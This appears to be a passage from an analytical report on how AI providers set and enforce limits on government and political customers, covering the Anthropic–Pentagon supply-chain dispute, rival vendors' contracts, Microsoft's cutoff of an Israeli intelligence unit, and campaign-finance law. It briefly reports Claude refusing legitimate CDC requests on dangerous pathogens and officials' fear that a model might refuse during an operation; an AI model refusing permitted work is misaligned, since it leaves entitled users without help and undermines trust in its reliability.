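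An incident in 2025 showed why an agency might need its own terms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. An agency that investigates outbreaks has good reason to ask about dangerous germs, but a model trained not to help make biological weapons may well refuse such questions. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. The refusals still hurt Anthropic later, because government lawyers repeatedly cited them as a reason to distrust Claude.

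The CDC's exception is easy to justify because a provider can readily confirm that the customer is the CDC, and the agency's need follows from its job. An exception for an intelligence agency requires much more trust, because the provider often gives up both a safeguard and the ability to see how the agency uses its system.

### How the Pentagon dispute began

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was on good terms with Anthropic for most of 2025. The Pentagon's security agency had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

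That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself picks targets and attacks them. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

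Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute in court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

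Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

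Within days the Treasury, the State Department, NASA and other agencies were cutting off Claude. Losing the Pentagon agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. It's much harder for a provider to plan for losing everyone who sells to a large customer than for losing that customer alone.

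### The government's case

The Pentagon's main argument was about who decides how the armed forces fight. In the United States, the elected president and the president's appointees decide, within limits set by Congress and the courts. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. If they did propose this, it was a bad arrangement, because an officer with minutes to act can't wait for a software company to respond.

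The department also worried that Claude would fail when it was needed. Anthropic trains its own principles into Claude, which had refused government users' requests more than once. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

Officials were especially alarmed when, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports, which Anthropic put before the court, that the company had raised concerns with the software firm Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode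 was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before it acted that the company did not object to that use. But officials could reasonably wonder what would happen if someone at the company did object to a future use.

Letting the contract lapse would have left Claude in the department's systems, because other contractors had built it into their products. The government argued that it needed a power that also covered subcontractors.

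*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) comes from a think tank close to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier takes on work the military depends on and then "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

### The company's case

Anthropic said its two limits came from knowing how its models behave. It believed Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law offered little protection.

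Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That offer is a strong argument against the designation, because the Pentagon could have left in an orderly way if it found the terms unacceptable.

The government's behaviour, including the Defense Production Act threat and Michael's friendly email, made its fear of sabotage harder to believe. In April, officials also began discussing work with Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency was already deploying it.

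The government's need for systems that work reliably in combat is a good reason to resist a limit on autonomous weapons. A system that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to act, and it is hard to write a contract that allows such a system but rules out one that hunts people. That need has little to do with surveillance of Americans, because building profiles of citizens is rarely an emergency. For surveillance, the government has to rely on its other argument, that elected officials should set the limits. That argument is weaker when the people under surveillance include voters, journalists and opponents of those officials.

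### Limits that existed only in the contract

The California court called the policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. From then on the model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read what users send it. A new version reaches the department only after the Pentagon and outside cloud companies have tested it. Claude Gov includes software that scores how risky each request looks, but the software can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

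These facts undercut the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, which government lawyers stopped defending in the California case. They also mean that Anthropic couldn't have checked whether the government was obeying the two limits that the company had risked billions of dollars to keep. If an intelligence office had used Claude to profile a million Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a whistleblower, a contractor or a newspaper, if at all.

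The limits could still have some effect. A written ban gives an agency's own lawyers a reason to object and makes contractors warier of helping. It also gives the provider grounds to end the agreement if it learns of a breach. Claude's training adds some technical protection because the model may refuse a request on its own, though it often can't determine the request's purpose.

### Why two courts disagreed

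Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The California court could review his use of the older law, along with the orders he and Trump had announced online. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review exclusions under the newer law.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
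| Law | Section 3252, which Congress passed for defence systems in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who has to pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Whether Anthropic fitted | No, because it had stated its terms openly | Yes, whatever its motives |
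| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic got a fair chance to respond | No, because it should have come before the penalty | Yes, because a later chance was enough |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | The exclusion stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking, not a supplier's public position on contract terms. She noted that the government no longer claimed Anthropic's technology was riskier than anyone else's, only that it couldn't trust the company, and she traced that distrust mainly to Anthropic's public statements. She ruled against Trump's government-wide ban and against Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government admitted had no basis in any statute. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose a different AI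 vendor.

The D.C. Circuit (2026) ruled two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the 2018 law covered Anthropic. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, explains how much of the decision depended on the meaning of two verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Under those definitions, a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply chain risk even if it does so openly and with good intentions.

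Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, also answered the point that Anthropic can't interfere with a deployed model. As Bot Mutiny reports, he wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". He reasoned that it will need new versions, and Anthropic will train its principles into each of them. This argument is better than the one about a remote off switch, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon's own testing of each new version wouldn't be enough.

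The wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, since both were looking at largely the same events. The majority's reasoning, reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on the timeline. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI for years, and the Pentagon had kept working with it and given it a contract. The department acted only when Anthropic rejected the term. Lin relied more on what officials wrote. In his memo recommending the designation, Michael listed Anthropic's contract demands, but he also wrote that the company's risk had grown because it was dealing with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

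The timeline supports the majority's account of why the relationship ended, but the memo and the public insults support Lin's account of why the government went so far beyond ending it. The D.C. Circuit also reviewed a smaller penalty, only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin considered a ban across the whole government and a boycott by every military contractor, which look much more like punishment.

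### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. She interpreted "manipulate" from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In her view, Congress didn't intend it for a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat. She didn't decide the free speech question because she thought the statute settled the case.

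CCIA adds that the majority's reading could turn ordinary licence terms into security risks. The association had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and its members sell to the government, so it has an interest in a narrow reading. But software licences often limit what a buyer may do, and the majority's definition gives no obvious way to tell an acceptable limit from a dangerous one. The statute does require an agency head to find that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures aren't reasonably available, but courts defer heavily to such findings on national security.

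Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the advance notice Congress required. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favouring the executive.

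The exclusion under the 2018 law has been in force since March, and it stands for now because the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military procurement during a war.

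The exclusion probably doesn't reach as far as Hegseth's first announcement suggested. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's briefing, government lawyers told the California court that under the section 3252 designation contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for the department. If the government reads the 2018 law the same way, a provider that refuses the Pentagon's terms loses defence sales but not its other business with defence contractors. That is still a large penalty for asking for a contract term, and the law gives the same power to the heads of other agencies.

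### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, but OpenAI said it had kept three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract tied the first two limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI said the versions in force at signing would bind the department even if the law or policy later changed. After critics called this too weak, OpenAI and the department added a sentence prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

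OpenAI relied more on controlling the service than on forbidding uses. It would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances. In principle this is stronger than what Anthropic had, because someone at the company might notice a breach. Amodei reportedly dismissed it as "safety theater" in a message to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer. How well it works depends on whether OpenAI can block a use that the Pentagon considers lawful, and neither side has publicly tested that. The military's request to OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" suggests that the company will be under pressure to block less.

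Google went further towards the government's position. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's classified agreement covers any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, and says that the system isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That statement of intent would be hard to enforce as a ban. xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work in February, according to Axios, with no comparable limits made public.

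The public knows these contracts mainly through company statements and leaks, so any ranking of them is tentative. On paper, Anthropic asked for the firmest limits and had the least ability to check whether they were followed. OpenAI accepted softer wording in exchange for being better able to monitor how its service is used. A provider that has to choose between firm limits and good monitoring should probably choose monitoring, because a limit is worth little if the provider can't detect breaches. But monitoring may reveal uses that the provider has no right to stop because the contract permits them.

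### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft has shown that a provider can cut off service to part of an army. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft had looked into earlier allegations and said in May that it had found no evidence that Israel's military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the new report, it hired an outside law firm to investigate.

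On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it had relied on its own business records, including those showing the ministry's use of AI services and how much storage it used in the Netherlands, and had not read the ministry's data.

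Other providers could learn from that method. A customer may be entitled to keep its content secret, but a cloud company still knows roughly how much data the customer stores and which tools it uses. If an agency said it wanted translation and then stored thousands of terabytes of audio, the company would have reason to ask for an explanation. Such records wouldn't have helped Anthropic with the Pentagon, because Anthropic didn't run the Pentagon's systems.

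Microsoft found the evidence only after journalists told it where to look. It left most of its work for the Israeli military in place, including cybersecurity. This made the decision easier to defend and to carry out, because cutting off an army's protection against hackers would have punished conduct unrelated to the recordings. The decision had a limited effect on the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article and, according to its sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

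Microsoft was also in a safer position than Anthropic. Microsoft's customer was another country's ministry, which couldn't exclude it from American defence contracts, and Microsoft sells so many other products that few governments could quickly do without it. A smaller company confronting its own government has neither advantage.

### When the customer can go elsewhere

A government that loses one supplier can try others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five providers could each supply a model good enough for a surveillance programme, and that each has an independent 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the government gets its model about two times in three. For all five to refuse 80% of the time, each provider's chance of refusing would have to be nearly 96%.

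Real providers don't decide independently, because they watch what happens to each other. If the government punishes the first company to refuse and the other four each become only 50% likely to follow it, the chance that all five refuse falls to about 6%. Henderson described roughly this danger. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

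The Pentagon replaced Anthropic fairly quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported on 10 September that the department had already moved 90% of its classified AI work away from the company. Moving that much took about six months, so the refusal made the department spend time and effort, but it didn't deprive the department of capable AI.

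Downloadable models make refusal weaker still. Anyone can copy and run them, so if one is good enough for the job, companies can't keep a government from getting it by refusing to sell. How much this matters depends on the task. Sorting millions of social media posts by political opinion doesn't need the best model, so a determined agency can do it with a free one. Finding new ways into a well-defended network may need a model that only a few companies have, so refusal can achieve much more there. A state that runs its own model also needs computers and engineers, which are harder for a small country to find than for a large one.

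A common standard would help by making providers refuse together. If there were a 70% chance that all five adopted and kept the same rule against profiling citizens, the agency would fail 70% of the time instead of 33%. A sixth provider that joined the standard wouldn't change that. A shared rule would also make it harder for a government to single out one company for punishment. But it would give five companies a lot of joint power over what a government may do, and a provider that stays outside the standard can win the contract.

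Legislation would work better than either, because it can forbid the use itself. If Congress banned the military from profiling Americans in bulk, the ban would apply whichever model the department used, including a free one. An "any lawful use" contract would then exclude the practice too. This would address the government's objection that a company shouldn't set the rules, and Anthropic's objection that the rules are out of date. But it would be difficult to get a legislature to restrict a government that its own majority may support. Someone would also have to check classified systems for violations, probably an inspector general or a congressional committee.

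### Ways to hold a government to its terms

A provider that wants to keep limits on a powerful customer has five main tools.

| Tool | What speaks for it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Contract limits | They cost little, and they give an agency's lawyers and whistleblowers something to point to | The provider may never learn of a breach |
| Technical limits | They work even when nobody is watching | They can block lawful work, and they can't tell whether a judge has approved a search |
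| Audit | It can find breaches that the agency would rather hide | The agency has to let the auditors in |
| Staged suspension | It stops the suspected abuse without cutting off everything else | The provider needs a way to switch off one unit or function |
| Exit | It ends the provider's part in the abuse | The agency can switch suppliers, and the government may retaliate |

The right mix of safeguards depends mostly on where the model runs. On a classified network, the provider can't monitor use or suspend access, so it has to rely mostly on the contract, the model's training and an outside audit.

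An audit doesn't have to give the provider access to military secrets. Claude Gov already scores the risk of each request, and the scores stay with the government. The contract could require the agency to keep them for a year and let its inspector general check the riskiest requests against warrants or other legal authority. The inspector would tell the provider only whether they had found a breach. This depends on an inspector whom the agency's leaders can't easily fire, and the provider should confirm this before signing.

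Staged suspension suits cases where the provider can see a problem but might have misunderstood it. Suppose a police force uses a hosted model to translate seized messages, and one of its units starts using it to rank protesters by influence. The provider could ask for an explanation within two days and, if it doesn't get a good one, stop that unit from using the model to compile profiles. If the unit tries to get around this, the provider suspends the unit's accounts and tells the force's oversight body. Officers translating messages in a kidnapping case keep their access throughout. If the contract sets out these steps in advance, taking them will look less like a political decision.

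Contracts with armed forces should also rule out sudden cut-offs. A provider could promise never to disable a model during an operation and to keep supporting it for, say, 180 days after either side ends the agreement. It could define any exceptions in advance, so that commanders don't have to ask the company for permission. It could also tell the customer which kinds of request each new version will refuse, and allow time for testing before it withdraws the old version. These promises would resolve most of the Pentagon's worries about reliability without weakening the limits much, since a limit on bulk surveillance doesn't depend on the provider being able to disable a model during a battle.

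A provider should also work out before it signs whether it could afford to leave. If one agency supplies a third of its revenue, a threat to leave isn't credible. Selling through several contractors doesn't reduce this dependence if they all serve the same agency. A provider in that position may do better to turn down the most sensitive work at the start, while the agency still has time to choose another supplier and the provider has less to lose.

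## Treating rival parties alike and staying within the law

A party that an AI provider turns away will probably suspect a political motive, as customers did when banks closed their accounts. A provider that screens campaigns therefore needs to be able to show that it treats rivals alike. It must also follow laws that limit whom it may refuse and whom it may help. The provider has an unusual conflict of interest as well, because AI companies' executives and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections.

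### What neutrality can mean

A provider could call itself neutral because it applies the same rules to every party, because every party gets the same results, or because its model's answers have no political slant. It can easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

Gmail's spam filter shows that the same rules can produce very different results for rival parties. In 2020 researchers at North Carolina State University signed test accounts up for the mailing lists of more than 200 candidates. In accounts where nobody interacted with the emails, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails as spam and 8.2% of Democratic ones. Republican committees complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign-finance law. The FEC's *MUR 7991* (2023) explains that the commission dismissed the complaint because Google had credibly said that it applied the filter to all bulk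 senders, whatever their politics, and for commercial reasons.

The gap didn't show that Google favoured Democrats. The filter learns partly from what users mark as spam, and the two parties' campaigns sent different emails. Microsoft's Outlook marked more Democratic emails as spam (95.8%) than Republican ones (75.4%). When the researchers moved every message out of the spam folder, Gmail's spam rate fell to about 5% for Republican emails and zero for Democratic ones. But candidates still lost donations when their fundraising emails went unread, whatever the reason.

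AI rules that apply to every party can still affect one more than another. A ban on AI-made ads, for example, would have hurt Republicans more than Democrats in 2026. A provider shouldn't try to equalise the results, because it would have to approve deceptive requests from one side or refuse harmless ones from the other. But unequal results are a good reason to check whether the rule is stricter than necessary.

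Even if a provider refuses nobody, its model can favour one party. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot arguing for Trump was less accurate than the one arguing for Harris. A Republican campaign using a model like that would have the same access as its rival but a worse product. Providers test for slant with paired prompts, for example by asking for the best case for each party's health policy and comparing the two answers. Anthropic published such a test, with 1,350 pairs, in November 2025. Comparing the answers takes judgement, because the evidence on a question may favour one side, and a model could then make both answers equally convincing only by misleading somebody.

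### When free or favoured service is an illegal contribution

US law forbids corporations from contributing to federal candidates or parties. Contributions can be services as well as money, so a provider that gives a campaign free or unusually cheap access to a model may be breaking the law, just as a printer would be if it printed the campaign's leaflets for free.

The main precedent for technology companies is the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2018-11* (2018). Microsoft wanted to offer free extra account security to candidates, parties and other customers likely to attract election hackers. The commission agreed, for four reasons, that this would not be a contribution.

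- Microsoft had commercial reasons. A hacked campaign would damage its brand, and the programme would give it valuable data about attacks.
- The offer fitted its ordinary business, which already included different packages for different kinds of customer and free security training.
- It would make the offer on a nonpartisan basis.
- It stood to gain more than publicity or goodwill.

The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, had doubts about the plan. Its *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2018-11, Draft A* (2018) pointed out that Microsoft wasn't proposing to give its non-political customers the same free service. According to Roll Call's *Campaigns, Parties Can Accept Free Service From Microsoft, FEC Says* (2018), the group also noted that technology companies were offering cheap services to lawmakers who could regulate them. The group's *Microsoft OK to Help Candidates Curb Cyber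 Threats, FEC Says* reports that the commissioners approved the plan 4–0 after changing the text to emphasise the threat of foreign interference.

Other companies can rely on the opinion if their plans are the same in every way that matters. Google's free security tools for campaigns look fairly close. Free speechwriting help is different, because a badly written speech doesn't damage the provider's brand as a hacked account might. In 1996 the commission told CompuServe, an early online service, that it couldn't give candidates free accounts in return for promotion and goodwill. An AI company that gave every candidate of every party a free premium subscription to win goodwill could therefore break the law even though it treated them all alike. It can safely offer candidates the free version that anyone can use and volume discounts that reflect its costs.

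Refusing a campaign is less risky under this law. In the Gmail case, the FEC wrote that a vendor doesn't have to serve committees of every ideology and can set "objective business criteria" for its customers. A provider that screens by written criteria should therefore be fairly safe. One that skipped the screening for candidates its managers liked, or gave them better terms, would find it much harder to show a commercial purpose.

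The law is looser for super PACs, which can't coordinate their spending with candidates but can generally accept money or services from corporations that don't have federal contracts. An AI company without such contracts could give a super PAC unlimited free use of its best model, but it couldn't give the same to the candidate the super PAC supports. Outside groups can therefore get free AI more easily than candidates can, and they have less to lose from deceiving voters.

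A provider unsure whether a plan is legal can't currently ask the Federal Election Commission (FEC). NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reports that the FEC fell below its minimum of four commissioners on 1 May 2025 and has since been unable to investigate, impose fines or issue formal guidance. The law still applies, and Garrett (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, notes that the FEC can enforce it once it has enough members again and that the Justice Department can bring criminal cases in the meantime. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reports that a Senate committee voted along party lines on 1 December to send two nominees to the full Senate. If the Senate confirms them, the commission will probably have two Republicans and two Democrats. Major decisions need four votes, so either party could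 block them.

### Discrimination law, speech rights and federal buyers

No general US federal law stops a business from turning away customers because of their politics, but some local laws do. The District of Columbia forbids businesses to refuse service because of political affiliation, which its Human Rights Act defines as belonging to or endorsing a political party. Seattle has a similar rule on political ideology. The District's law matters most here because the national party committees have their headquarters there, and it covers businesses that serve people in the District even if they have no premises there. A provider that refused all campaigns, or every request for a fake video, would probably comply, since neither policy depends on party. A provider that served Democrats but refused Republicans would risk a lawsuit, even if the FEC found no illegal contribution.

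A provider might answer that it has its own right to free speech. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate content. Florida's law would have fined platforms up to $250,000 a day for removing a candidate for statewide office. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling. But the majority explained that a company's choice of which posts to show in its feed is protected expression, and that a state can't override those choices just to get what it considers a better political balance.

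An AI company could argue fairly plausibly that it makes a similar choice when it trains a model not to write propaganda. The argument is weaker when the company refuses to open an account. A campaign that wants help with its budget isn't asking the provider to publish anything, so the refusal looks more like a shop turning away a customer, which discrimination law has long regulated. *Moody* also wasn't about AI models, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether moderation decisions left to an AI would have the same protection.

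An executive order President Trump signed in July 2025 also requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking these terms may have to pay for the model's removal. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions.

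The order covers the models that agencies buy and doesn't set rules for how a provider treats campaigns. It can still affect the models campaigns use, because a provider usually sells much the same model to everyone. The officials who judge whether a model is neutral work for a president who belongs to one of the parties, and the order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. A provider could pass this test and still look slanted to Democrats. If it fails, it may lose federal business, and the retaliation against Anthropic suggests the penalty could go further.

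### Why Google and Meta stopped running political ads in Europe

Strict duties can also lead companies to drop political customers. The European Union's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Publishers must label political ads and disclose who paid, how much, and which election or vote the ad concerns. They may use personal data to target people only if those people have explicitly agreed to that use for political ads, and they may not profile people by religion, health or political opinion. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual turnover.

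Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU rather than comply with its rules on them. Google announced this in November 2024, complaining that the definition of a political ad was too broad to apply reliably. Meta followed in July 2025, citing operational problems and legal uncertainty, and its ban also covered ads about social issues. A large party can move its budget to television, posters and direct mail, but a new party or a small charity may have depended on a few hundred euros of online ads.

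Both companies had an interest in making the law look unworkable, so their explanations don't prove that nobody could comply. Political ads were also a small part of their business, so leaving cost them little. But that makes the precedent more relevant to AI, because campaigns are tiny customers for AI providers too. If lawmakers required providers to vet every campaign in detail and fined them heavily for mistakes, many would sensibly stop serving campaigns. Lighter duties, limited to a few risky uses, would give them less reason to leave.

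### AI companies' money in the 2026 elections

AI companies have a direct interest in who wins elections because the winners will write the laws on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Most of it came from two networks that disagree about regulation. Leading the Future wants light rules and one national framework that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) explains that their policies overlap more than their ads suggest, since both groups accept some regulation and the head of Public First's parent organisation accepts that a comprehensive federal law could replace state ones.

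The amounts below for the first two networks come from the writer Molly White's tracker, in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. Meta's come from Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

| Network | Donors with ties to AI companies | Spending | Whom it backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors in OpenAI, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | $37.6 million in 50 federal races | $18.8 million for Republicans, $10.6 million for Democrats, $8.2 million against one Democrat |
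| Public First | Six people at Anthropic, $3.2 million together, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei | $23.3 million in 14 federal races by 22 October | $15.6 million for Democrats, $6.5 million for Republicans, $0.8 million against Republicans |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta, $110 million committed by February | Aimed mainly at state politics, so outside the $79 million | Candidates of both parties |

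Smaller groups spent most of the rest. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million on Michigan's Senate race and $810,000 on Maine's, backing Republicans who lost both, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First network. Anthropic (2026) says the money is for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that neither organisation mentioned this restriction at first, although prominent news articles had said the money would fund super PACs. The restriction helps, but a large gift for education can free an organisation's other money for elections. Outsiders can't easily check whether this has happened.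 Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that Public First Action passes money to super PACs without having to name its own donors.

#### The campaign of Alex Bores

The conflict was sharpest in New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, was running in the Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him and Public First spent $13.2 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

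If Bores' campaign had needed OpenAI's permission to run a chatbot for voters, it would have been asking a company whose president was helping to pay for ads against him. Anthropic's chief executive had given $1 million to the network supporting Bores. No public evidence suggests that either company treated his campaign differently from others. But OpenAI would have had trouble persuading Bores' supporters that a refusal was fair, and Anthropic would have had the same trouble with Lasher's supporters if it had refused Lasher's campaign.

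In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, White says the super PACs largely wanted to send a message to other candidates who might support stricter rules, so winning one seat may not have been their main purpose. Screening would add to that pressure if candidates also feared losing their AI tools because of it, even if no company intended this.

Screening the companies paid by Leading the Future's super PACs would be an awkward test of OpenAI's impartiality, because OpenAI's president funds those super PACs. A Campaign Legal Center complaint alleges that two of them sent more than 90% of their spending, over $10 million, to two Delaware companies that were registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the allegation, which the FEC can't investigate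 without a quorum. A provider that asks political vendors who is behind them would have good reason to ask these two companies.

Executives have a right to spend their own money on politics, and they don't speak for everyone at their companies. The head of Public First Action told CNBC that his group had received donations from employees of OpenAI and Google. Owners of printing firms and television stations also give to candidates, but AI companies have much more to gain or lose from the laws the winners pass, and they would judge requests under rules that leave them a lot of discretion.

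### Auditing refusals

The obvious way to look for favouritism is to compare refusal rates by party. If a provider gets 200 applications from the campaigns of each of two parties and refuses 30 from one and 16 from the other, the refusal rates are 15% and 8%, a gap of 7 points.

To find out whether chance could explain the gap, an auditor starts by assuming that party makes no difference. The provider refused 46 of 400 applications overall, or 11.5%. With 200 applications from each party, the typical gap from chance alone, which statisticians call the standard error, is

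√(0.115 × 0.885 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points.

The actual gap is about 2.2 times that. If party made no difference, a gap of at least 7 points in either direction would occur about 3% of the time.

This doesn't mean that the provider is 97% likely to be biased, because an auditor who ran 12 such comparisons on a fair provider, perhaps one a month for a year, would have about a 31% chance of finding at least one result this unusual. An audit can also miss real differences. If the provider's true refusal rates were 15% and 8%, an audit of this size would fail to reach the usual 5% threshold about four times in ten. The comparison is nearly useless for a small party with a dozen applications.

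The bigger problem is that the parties may have asked for different things. Imagine that the provider approves every application to draft text and refuses one in five applications to make realistic video, regardless of party. If the first party sent 150 video applications and the second sent 80, the provider would refuse 30 from the first and 16 from the second, only because the first party sent more video applications.

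Comparing similar applications would reveal this, but it wouldn't settle whether one in five is the right refusal rate for video. A manager could have chosen a strict video rule to hurt the first party. Equal totals don't prove fairness either, since a provider could refuse 23 applications from each party even though one party's requests were much more harmful.

#### Matched test requests

Matched tests deal with much of this by holding the request constant. The auditor copies a real application, changes only the party and the names, and sends the two versions to different reviewers, who don't know it's a test. This answers Google's complaint that the Gmail study compared emails that weren't alike.

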